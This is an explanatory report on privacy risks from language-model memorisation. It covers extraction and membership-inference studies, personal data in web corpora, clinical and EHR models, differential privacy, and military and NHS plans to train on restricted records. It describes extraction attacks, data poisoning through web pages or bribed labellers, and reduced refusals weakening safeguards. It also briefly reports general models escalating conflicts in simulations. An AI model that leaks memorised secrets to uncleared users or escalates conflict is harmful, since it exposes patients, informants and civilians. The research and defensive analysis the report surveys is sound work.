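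Extraction means getting a model to output memorised text. In the usual test, researchers give the model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether its next 50 tokens match the document exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training text that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of the first four words.

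Membership inference means telling whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or part of it, and looks for signs that the model predicts it unusually well. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients' records, anyone who could show that a person's record was in the training data would learn that person's diagnosis, even if the model never output any of the record.

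Output that matches a text does not prove that the model memorised it, because some text is easy to predict or already implied by the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) re-examines an earlier study that reported extracting a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The researchers got the same line from Llama 2, but they also got a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. A sound test therefore includes text that the model has never seen, and counts only how much more often the model reproduces text from its training data.

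### What increases memorisation

Carlini and colleagues made the classic measurements of retention on GPT-Neo, a family of general models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. GPT-Neo's training data, the Pile, is a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text, so the team could take prompts directly from it. They counted a passage as extracted only if the model exactly reproduced the 50 tokens that followed the prompt.

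Larger models memorised more. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extracted passages by 19 percentage points. To check that larger models weren't just better at guessing, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

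Repetition had a similar effect. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the corpus, but did so steadily more often as the number of copies rose into the hundreds. Longer prompts also revealed more, with the largest model completing 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one. Someone who already has most of a document can therefore extract more of the rest, but has less left to learn. An audit that uses only short prompts will miss some of what the model has memorised.

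These percentages come from a sample in which Carlini and colleagues deliberately included a lot of repeated text. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the whole corpus, which is still about 8 gigabytes.

Later work mostly supports these findings. In tests of multilingual models, *Shared Path* (2025) found that lengthening the prompt from 35 to 135 tokens usually increased memorisation. Larger GPT-type models, which predict the next token, memorised more than smaller ones, but a different design did not show the same pattern. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a slightly altered copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. The models mainly pieced together overlapping wording, rather than passages with the same meaning.

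Newer models can memorise less than older ones. *VaultGemma* (2025), a Google report, compares several generations of the company's open-weight Gemma models. Memorisation was detectable in every model with ordinary training, but it fell over time, which the developers attribute to changes in design and training. Outsiders can rarely run such tests on commercial models, because the prompts must come from the training data, which few companies disclose.

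### Personal data in web corpora

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent count of personal data in a web corpus. It examined a random 0.1% (12.8 million samples) of DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. The dataset's creators took the links from Common Crawl archives dating from 2014 to 2022, and users have downloaded it more than two million times.

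There was still too much to read in full, so the team used software to extract text from the images and flag possible personal information, then checked the flagged samples by hand. The team found credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

The team made its most careful estimate for résumés and cover letters:

| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
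| Search for words such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae" | 3,770 |
| Image still available for download | 3,634 |
| Legible and not an obvious fake | 805 |
| At least three details match a real person's public profile or news coverage | 168 |

The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so 168 documents imply about 168,000 in total, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 after allowing for sampling error. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed résumés without the chosen words and the team could not match people who had no public profile. Some of the 168 documents gave home addresses, religion, disabilities or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

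CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the tool missed at least 100 million real faces. Taking a document off one website does not necessarily remove it from the corpus. The team traced an image of a military document with a social security number to a social media account in the same name, but CommonPool had collected the image from a different site.

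The audit measured what is in the dataset, not what a model retains. CommonPool is mainly for training image models. Language models' web corpora often start from the same Common Crawl archives, so they probably contain similar documents, but this is an inference. Most résumés probably appear only once or a few times, which makes them harder to extract than a widely copied page, but 20 of the 168 appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

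### Models trained on clinical notes

A narrow corpus can consist almost entirely of sensitive text. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, tested whether a model trained on such a corpus would reveal which patients had which illnesses. They used the MIMIC-III notes from the Boston hospital, which no longer contained the patients' names. To imitate a hospital's private records, they gave each patient an invented name and put it wherever the original had been. They then continued pretraining BERT on the notes.

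The main test gave the model a sentence such as "Mr John Doe is a patient with", followed by a blank, and ranked possible illnesses by how likely the model rated each one to fill it. The AUROC was only 53% for illnesses mentioned in the notes. Ranking illnesses by how common they were, without using the name at all, gave 93%. Putting the patient's name in every sentence of the notes raised the model's score only to 54%. The score reached 78% only when the training text consisted entirely of sentences linking a name to an illness, still below the ranking by frequency.

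The researchers also trained a second model to find illnesses in BERT's internal representation of a name and an illness. This model worked slightly better when they left out the name, so it had mostly learned which illnesses were common. Membership inference, which tried to tell which names had been in the notes, also failed, with an AUROC of 51% (chance is 50%).

These results are reassuring only for similar models and notes. BERT fills in blanks and is poor at writing text, and only 0.3% of the sentences contained a patient's surname. Lehman and colleagues expected larger models that write text to leak more, and advised hospitals to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

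#### Newer medical language models

Tests of newer models support that warning. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, compared medical models with the general models behind them. They gave each model 50 tokens from a medical document and checked whether its response contained 30 consecutive tokens of the original:

| Training text | General model | Rate | Medical model | Rate |
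|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.23% | Meditron, 7 billion | 10.48% |
| Full biomedical papers | Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.18% | Meditron, 7 billion | 0.25% |
| Boston hospital notes (MIMIC-III) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.10% | Me-LLaMA, 13 billion | 15.32% |

The difference in model size is unlikely to explain such a large increase on hospital notes. However, a high rate does not always mean that the model reveals private information. Of the 400 longer matches from the guidelines that the researchers read, 192 were the same website disclaimer. Other matches contained useful knowledge, such as drug instructions.

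The team also fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, with identifying details left in. The task was to diagnose the patient. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reproduced 30 consecutive tokens from a record:

| Prompt length | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
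| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

Fine-tuning also raised the accuracy of the model's first diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%, so the hospital would have had a reason to do it. But across 10,000 responses, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Li and colleagues checked each identifier against the patient's notes.

The prompts came from the patients' own records, so an outsider without any part of a record would find extraction harder. The model may also have copied some of the identifiers, especially ages, from the prompt or guessed them correctly. Even before it had trained on the records, the model matched 7% of them after long prompts, which shows that prompts reveal some of the text.

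Developers often stop fine-tuning when performance on new cases peaks, but this does not prevent memorisation. In a medical version of Llama 3, diagnostic accuracy peaked on the seventh pass through the data, while memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth. Later training did not remove much memorised text either. When Meditron was fine-tuned on exam questions, its rate of exact 50-token matches with the guidelines it had already trained on fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%.

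### Models of coded health records

Developers train some medical models on coded records instead of notes. These records contain no names, but an unusual combination of events can still identify a patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents six tests for such models and applies them to EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, a later collection of records from the same Boston hospital.

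In one test, the researchers gave the model part of a patient's history, removed any codes directly about a sensitive condition, and checked whether the model predicted that condition. The table gives AUROCs in percent:

| Information in the prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic details such as age | 54.8 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| First 10 codes | 67.2 | 70.6 | 66.9 |
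| First 50 codes | 74.2 | 75.1 | 72.4 |

The scores rose as the prompt revealed more about the patient, but they would also rise for a model with good medical knowledge and no memory of the patient. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, which is a reasonable guess. In a more worrying case, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old whose record mentioned little more than a history of falls. To check for memorisation, Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest changing details such as the patient's age. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may have memorised the individual.

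They also tried membership inference on 10,000 records, using up to 1,024 tokens of each patient's history. Patients in the training data scored slightly higher than other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found a better way to distinguish memorisation from medical knowledge. They trained a model with about 50 million parameters on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV and held out other patients for comparison. In a second version of the training data, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Researchers call such planted text a canary. A model cannot predict a random label from medical knowledge, so it can recover the label only by memorising it.

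| Test | Patients in the training data | Patients kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that revealed a depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Recovery of the random label (AUROC) | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| Recovery of the label by a model overfitted to 1,000 patients (AUROC) | 100% | 50.0% |

For the depression test, the team gave the model just enough of each depressed patient's history to distinguish it from every other history in the training set. The model was no more likely to reveal the diagnosis of a patient it had trained on than that of one it hadn't. The random labels left a weak but measurable trace in the full model, which rarely favoured the right label strongly. The overfitted model recalled practically every label, which shows that the test could detect strong memorisation.

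Stibbe and colleagues caution that their depression test could miss some leaks. The prompts were short, and the diagnosis often came much later in the record, possibly after the point where the model's output ended. Their model was also far smaller than the language models in the Yale experiment. The contrast between the two experiments therefore does not prove that coded records are safer than notes.

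### Is narrow data safer?

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026) argues that large general models pose a broader set of privacy risks than smaller systems trained on limited datasets. General models clearly put a wider range of people's data at risk, since a model trained only on one hospital's notes cannot reproduce a stranger's résumé from the web. However, most specialised models start from a general one and probably keep much of what it had memorised.

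The risk may well be higher for people in a narrow corpus. In the CommonPool audit, about one sample in 76,000 was a résumé that the team could match to a real person, whereas every note in a hospital's corpus concerns a patient. The same patient also appears repeatedly, with an average of about 45 notes for each of the 27,906 patients in the data Lehman and colleagues used. Developers add to this repetition by training on small datasets many times, as the NYU team did with 96 passes.

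Researchers have tested parts of this argument. Medical models reproduced more of their hospital notes than general models did, and a model overfitted to 1,000 patients memorised nearly all of their labels. It is still an inference that a specialised model exposes each person more than a general one does, because none of these experiments trained the same model on broad and narrow data and then ran the same attack on both. Li and colleagues describe memorisation in medicine as significantly higher than in general fields, but their percentages are not comparable with those of Carlini and colleagues. Li and colleagues counted any 30-token match in a long response, whereas Carlini and colleagues required the next 50 tokens to match exactly.

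The form of a model's output also affects how much sensitive information users can extract. NYUTron's finished readmission model returns a probability, so an ordinary user cannot ask it to write out a patient's note. A chat model fine-tuned on the same notes could reproduce them for anyone who can use it, including staff who are not cleared to see every record.

### Removing duplicates and identifiers

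Because repetition increases memorisation, developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicate documents, as the Olmo team did. This takes some computing but rarely removes anything the model needs. It does not prevent all memorisation, because Carlini and colleagues extracted some passages that occurred only a few times, and Shilov and colleagues found that standard deduplication methods leave near-copies in place. If the effects of near-copies simply add up, ten near-copies of a letter could increase memorisation as much as eight exact copies.

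Developers also often repeat narrow data on purpose, so a model may go through each document dozens of times even if the dataset contains no duplicates. Fewer passes would reduce memorisation but could also reduce accuracy. In the Yale experiment, stopping at the third pass would have meant losing the improvement in diagnosis between the third and seventh passes.

De-identification, the removal of identifying details, limits the harm that memorised text can do. Software finds names, dates, addresses and similar details, then deletes them or replaces them with invented ones. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, at least for predicting readmission. GatorTron performed about as well as NYUTron despite being trained on de-identified notes, although the models differed in other ways too.

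However, automatic detection software misses some identifiers. Li and colleagues read 200 of the Yale model's responses that overlapped substantially with the original notes, and found 30 identifiers that the software had missed. Of these, 23 were only mentions of a patient's sex, but the others were dates, ages and locations. The responses also contained 98 sensitive details that standard definitions of an identifier do not cover, such as drug use, family deaths and unusual treatments. Deleting all such details would remove much of the medical content that the model is supposed to learn from.

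Hong and colleagues cite research which found that deleting some personal information from the training data can lead a model to memorise more of what is left. A developer should therefore repeat the extraction test after cleaning the data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. It applies to a training method, M, and two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record:

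P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would output Anna's phone number. Under the formula, the probability of such a result when Anna's record is included is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a tiny allowance, δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. When ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4.

Suppose a model trained without Anna's record would output her number by chance one time in a million. With ε at 2, adding her record can raise this to at most about 7.4 in a million. The guarantee is much weaker for results that were already likely. If the original probability were 20%, the formula would give an upper limit of 148%, which has no effect because no probability can exceed 100%.

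Membership inference has a similar limit. An attacker who starts with even odds that Anna's record was in the training data can become at most about 88% sure that it was, since 7.4 ÷ 8.4 is 0.88. This limit holds for any attack on the finished model, as long as δ is negligible.

In ordinary training, the software calculates how each example would adjust the weights and applies the average. Differentially private training caps the size of each example's adjustment and adds random noise to the total. The cap stops an unusual record from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect that remains. The model still learns general patterns because many examples push the weights in the same direction.

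#### VaultGemma

Google used this method for the whole pretraining of VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters. It trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens it had used for the earlier Gemma 2. To keep the noise from overwhelming what the model learned, the team used large batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. Over 100,000 steps, the model trained on about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the corpus.

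The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10, or about one in nine billion. The team then tested the model on around a million training passages, giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. The team detected no memorisation, even counting near matches.

Privacy was expensive, as the scores on four public tests show. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a newer Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

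| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap to Gemma 3 in the table may come from that model's newer design and training rather than from private training. The largest loss was on trivia, which requires a model to remember specific facts.

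The guarantee covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each copy of a repeated document counts as a separate sequence, so the guarantee weakens as copies accumulate. For three copies, ε is effectively 6 and e^ε is about 400. A hospital would have the same problem with patients who have dozens of notes each. To protect a patient rather than a single passage, it would need to treat all of that patient's notes as one record, which normally requires more noise.

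#### Private fine-tuning

Most organisations cannot pretrain a model privately, but they could apply differential privacy when they fine-tune a general model on their own records. This protects only the fine-tuning data, and anything the general model has already memorised stays in its weights.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested what such training does to factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Some were about scientific or AI topics and were too recent to have been in the model's original training data. The model then wrote articles on those topics from their titles alone, and software checked each claim against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that were supported:

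| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private training removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning, and all of it on AI topics at the stricter setting. Graduate students who checked a sample of the AI articles also found more unsupported claims after private training. Both settings also give much weaker privacy guarantees than VaultGemma's. At an ε of 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, and at 16 it is almost 9 million.

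When the privately trained models had failed to learn a fact, they wrote false statements rather than leaving it out, because the noise spread probability over more possible next tokens. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues varied how often each fact appeared in the training data. A privately trained model learned a fact only if the fact occurred several times, and under the strictest privacy settings the model did not learn even the most frequent ones. A model trained this way on hospital records would learn common patterns of care more easily than details of a rare disease, which may appear in only one or two patients' records.

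## What changes when a model is trained on confidential or secret records?

Training a shared model on restricted records can give all its users access to information that only some of them are allowed to read. An organisation can restrict each file to certain readers, but ordinary training uses every file to adjust the same weights. The most reliable protection is to leave restricted records out of training, or to limit the model to people who are already allowed to read everything in its training data. Neither measure settles whether the organisation had permission to train on the records. That was the main dispute over a model trained on the health records of most people in England.

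### The access problem

Suppose a military headquarters holds a report that names an informant working in a port. The headquarters allows its 40 intelligence analysts to read the report, but not its 400 supply planners. The file server has a list of permitted readers for each report, so a planner who tries to open this one gets an error message.

The headquarters then fine-tunes one chat model on all its reports and gives it to both groups. Training adjusts the same weights for every report, and the weights keep no record of where information came from or who may see it. A planner who asks whom to contact about security in the port might get the informant's name, with no sign that it is secret.

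A small risk per question adds up over many questions. If each relevant question from a planner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the name, and the planners ask 2,000 such questions a year, the probability of at least one disclosure in a year is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%, assuming the outcomes are independent.

These numbers are invented, and the real rate could be much lower or higher. Researchers have measured extraction mainly on web text and medical records, not intelligence reports. But longer prompts reveal more memorised text, so insiders are better placed than outsiders to extract a secret. For example, a planner with a censored copy of the report already has most of the prompt.

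The headquarters could tell the model who is asking and instruct it to withhold certain facts, or have another program check the answers. An instruction makes disclosure less likely but doesn't rule it out, and a checking program may miss a secret that the model has paraphrased. Permissions also change. If the headquarters later restricts a report to fewer people, the file server can apply the new list at once, but the model would need retraining without the report.

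### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the US Defense Department was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder, the department had allowed models to process classified data but not to be trained on it. The new training could put information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into a model's weights.

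Under the plan, the department would still own the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see any of it. The department also intended to test how well the models performed with unclassified data before using classified data. Training on classified data is expected to improve performance on military tasks that public text covers poorly. As with hospital records, the gain would probably be largest where analysts had recorded outcomes, such as whether an assessment proved correct.

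These safeguards protect the data mainly from outsiders. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, about leaks inside the department. A model trained on one unit's secrets could reveal them to another unit that is not cleared to know them. A secure data centre does not prevent this, because both units are legitimate users.

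#### Running models on classified networks

A model can also run on a classified network without being trained on anything there. Including a classified document in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The document may remain in stored conversations, but the department can restrict or delete those like any other file.

The Pentagon has moved much faster on this kind of use. In July 2025, it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the resulting prototypes became the basis for AI tools on the department's classified networks. In February 2026, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told executives that it wanted advanced models on both unclassified and classified systems, according to *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified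 Networks* (Kyiv Post, citing Reuters). In May, the department reached agreements with AI companies to run their models on classified networks. Those agreements are separate from the training plan.

The department has since replaced Anthropic, one of its main suppliers. Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and the two sides are now in court. Michael estimated that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

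Replacing models is easier when they have only received classified data as input and were not trained on it. If the department had trained Anthropic's models on secret records, it would have had to repeat the training on each replacement and then guard or destroy the old weights.

No one has publicly confirmed that training on classified data has begun. Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform, as tuned for government. But GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, so the tuning does not imply that the models were trained on secrets. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that in August an OpenAI product joined the tools approved for unclassified work, after months of security testing.

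If training does begin, the department's other requirements could make leaks more likely. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites contract papers showing that the department asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". Commanders have good reason to want a model that does not refuse lawful military requests. However, refusal is also one of the few safeguards against users extracting secrets from the model's weights, and training that reduces refusals in general could weaken it.

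### Should military systems avoid commercial models?

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that governments may need to keep military systems and personal data separate from commercial general models. They focus on the use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. They argue that debate about AI and national security has concentrated on hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected these existing uses.

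One concern about broad training data is that it contains details of civilians' lives that companies have scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. Advertisers use such details to target advertisements, and an army could use them to find and follow people. Because commercial models are widely available, a hostile state could query one for this information or try to extract its training data, even without access to the weights.

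The researchers also argue that commercial models expose military systems to more kinds of attack. An attacker can develop a method on a public model and use it against a military version of the same model. An attacker could also plant material in the web pages that developers collect for training, or bribe one of the many people who label data and rate answers. Military engineers normally document every component of a critical system so they can check where it came from. They cannot do this for a commercial model whose data and labour are largely undisclosed.

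The third concern is unreliable targeting. One contractor has advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources, and opponents can plant false information in those sources. General models have also tended to escalate conflicts in simulations. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, as examples of systems that guide attacks with error-prone predictions based on personal data. They link these systems to a large number of civilian deaths.

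#### Replies to the argument

Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that the three Israeli targeting systems are not general models. These examples therefore do not show that commercial models are the problem, since purpose-built systems can fail in the same way. They also accept that a model built only for the military would still sometimes be inaccurate and that attackers could still extract its training data. Their evidence supports strict limits on automated targeting regardless of what data the model was trained on.

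Building separate military models would not remove personal data from commercial models, which a hostile state could still use. Deleting that data from the training corpus would help only where a model relies on what it memorised. In one of the paper's examples, smart glasses, face recognition and a language model were used together to identify strangers and their jobs. Face recognition found web pages about each person and the language model read them, so removing personal data from its training data would not have prevented this.

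Separation could also reduce capability considerably. A military that excluded all commercial models would have to pretrain its own, and models trained only on narrow text have rarely matched those with broad pretraining. EdgeRunner 20B came close to GPT-5 on several military tests, but it started from an OpenAI model and so inherited whatever that model's corpus contained. Michael also argued that relying on a single model is dangerous because it might fall behind the best available. A military-only model would always carry this risk, since its owner would have to keep up with several commercial companies at once.

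One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing tools rather than weaker models. GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents, connect other programs or use the model inside their email. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that isolation can make staff less productive even when the model is good.

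The concern about untraceable components is the hardest to answer, but a military could address part of it without giving up broad data. It could start from a general model with a published corpus, such as Olmo 3, and use software to search the nearly 6 trillion tokens for personal data and planted text. This search is impossible when the developer keeps the corpus secret. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves leave open whether military-only models would be more accurate or protect intelligence better, and ask governments to assess both before building them.

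### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

Foresight, a model trained on health records from about 57 million people in England, is a close civilian parallel to the Pentagon's plan. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chat model predicts the next token. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the data covered November 2018 to December 2023 and contained more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions.

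The researchers hoped to identify patients who would benefit from early treatment. According to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, such treatment might significantly improve or save lives. Data on the whole population would also include people with rare diseases, whom smaller datasets often miss.

NHS England removed names and other direct identifiers from the records. To limit access, the researchers trained Foresight inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a closed computer system for approved projects. Neither the records nor the model could leave the system, and according to the research team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), the model's predictions had to stay inside too. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing but had no access to the records or the model.

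#### The dispute over consent

The main objection was about permission. Part of the data came from GPs (family doctors), who had shared their patients' records for Covid-19 research. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said that no one had told it these records were being used to train an AI model. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported in June 2025 that NHS England had then paused the project. The college also wanted NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, according to RCGP (2025).

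The two sides disagreed about what counts as Covid-19 research. Chris Tomlinson, the lead researcher, told The Independent that the team was predicting Covid-19 outcomes and testing whether the model could predict the onset of more than 1,000 other conditions. A pandemic affects many aspects of health, so some of this work could reasonably fall within the original purpose. But a model that predicts so many conditions is also a general medical tool, which the GPs had not agreed to help build. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), it is particularly difficult to decide whether consent for one project allows researchers to put the data into a general model with unforeseen uses.

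Critics also challenged the claim that the data were anonymous. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by a medical privacy campaign group, gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. Her name was not in the data, but the dates of the births were almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who knew those dates and had access to the data could find her record and every diagnosis in it. UK guidance therefore treats such records as personal data even without names.

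The complaint also alleges that Foresight skipped the doctors' advisory group that normally reviews uses of GP data. NHS England says the project went through a rigorous approval process in which members of the public took part.

The ICO's reasoning is hard to check because it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone asked for it (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). The most detailed account is *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, a critic. It says the ICO held NHS England legally responsible for the data, rather than the research charity that ran the approvals, and accepted that Foresight was a Covid-19 project.

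#### Present status

Foresight was still on hold after the researchers published a preprint about it in August 2026, according to medConfidential. In the passages medConfidential quotes, the researchers say they had trained several versions, including at least one on the full dataset, and had begun to evaluate them before the pause. But they had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment, so outsiders cannot judge the model's accuracy. A government direction in 2026 allowed wider reuse of the pandemic GP data, which could remove one obstacle for similar projects.

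The pause also leaves open what should happen to a finished model. The preprint anticipates real-time use, which would mean giving the model to hospitals. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that only findings should leave the secure environment, such as which treatment works best for which patients. Other researchers can check such findings, whereas a model of several gigabytes might contain patient data that no one can see. Releasing only findings would protect patients well, but Foresight could not then make predictions for individual patients unless hospitals could send queries into the secure environment.

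### Ways to limit access

An organisation has several alternatives to training one shared model on everything:

| Method | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each clearance | Records above the user's clearance | Records that share a clearance but not the same permitted readers | Repeated training, with less data for lower clearances |
| Retrieval with permission checks | Records the user may not open | Records with the wrong label | No learning of patterns across many records |
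| Offline model | Records and questions, from the vendor and the internet | Secrets in the weights, from other users or a thief | Smaller models, fewer tools and slower updates |
| Federated training | Raw records, which stay at each site | Anything the finished model has memorised | Coordination between sites with different data |

#### Separate models

A model trained only on records that all its users may read cannot reveal a restricted record to any of them. If an organisation has three levels of secrecy, and people cleared for a higher level may also read everything below it, three models are enough.

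Many organisations also restrict records by project or region. If there are ten such categories and staff can hold any combination of them, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of permissions. Only some of these would occur in practice, but training costs would still multiply. Thomson Reuters spent a little under $450,000 on the final training run for one legal model, so ten runs of that size would cost nearly $4.5 million. An organisation would have to repeat them whenever it changed its base model.

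A cheaper version uses low-rank adaptation to train a small set of added weights for each category. The organisation would load only the sets that match the user's permissions. Sets trained separately may not work well together, so the organisation would have to test the combinations.

#### Retrieval with permission checks

Retrieval leaves restricted records in an ordinary document store. When a user asks a question, the software first excludes every document that the user is not allowed to open. It then searches the rest and gives the best matches to the model. In the headquarters example, a planner's search would never reach the report about the informant. Filtering first is important because a model that has read the report might reveal the informant's name even if instructed not to.

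*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends building such permissions into the system and enforcing them during both retrieval and training, rather than only writing them into a policy. This is fairly easy with retrieval, where a change in permissions takes effect with the next question. The organisation must also restrict saved answers, since an analyst's answer can contain the same secrets as the documents it draws on.

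The method depends on accurate labels. In October 2026, the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information. A department memo blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Better labels would make retrieval safer and more useful, but if the AI wrongly marked a secret report as unrestricted, every user could retrieve it. Correcting the label would stop further disclosure through the retrieval system. If the department had already trained a model on the report, it would also have to retrain the model.

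Retrieval cannot replace training when the useful pattern, such as which kinds of intelligence source tend to be wrong, is spread across thousands of records.

#### Offline models

An offline model runs on computers that the organisation controls, with no connection to the vendor. EdgeRunner 20B, for example, is small enough to run on a laptop. A unit can use it without sending questions or documents elsewhere, and outsiders cannot query it over the internet.

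Running a model offline does not separate the users who share it. Anyone who steals a laptop that holds the model gets the weights and can try to extract their contents as often as they like. The model also keeps any flaw that an attacker planted before the organisation downloaded it. The offline setup is safest when the weights contain nothing secret and the restricted documents are kept in an encrypted store with permission checks.

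#### Federated training

Federated training lets several organisations train one model without pooling their records. A central server sends the model to each site, which trains it on local data and returns only the changed weights. The server combines the results and repeats the process. A common rule gives each site influence in proportion to its number of patients:

shared weight = sum over sites of (patients at site ÷ all patients) × site's weight

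*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) uses data from 22,000 patients at the University of Chicago, 65,758 at Northwestern Medicine and 34,495 at a Boston hospital. If each site's influence on the shared model were proportional to its number of patients, Northwestern would have 54% of the influence and Chicago 18%. If training at Northwestern raised a model weight by 0.10 and training at the other sites left it unchanged, the shared weight would rise by 0.054. The same change at Chicago alone would raise it by 0.018, so the model might fit Northwestern's patients better than Chicago's.

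*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) notes that federated training does not by itself fix local bias, inconsistent labels or leaks through the weight updates that sites send. Federated training also leaves it unclear who is responsible for the model's errors. Sites can add differential privacy to limit leaks, but this usually lowers accuracy.

Federated training could have given GPs more control over Foresight, since each practice could have declined to take part. But few practices have the computers or staff to train a model, so they would have needed regional centres to do it for them. The method would do little to solve the Pentagon's access problem, because every unit would receive the same finished model, including anything it had memorised from other units' data.

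## Does controlling the corpus keep harmful material out of a model?

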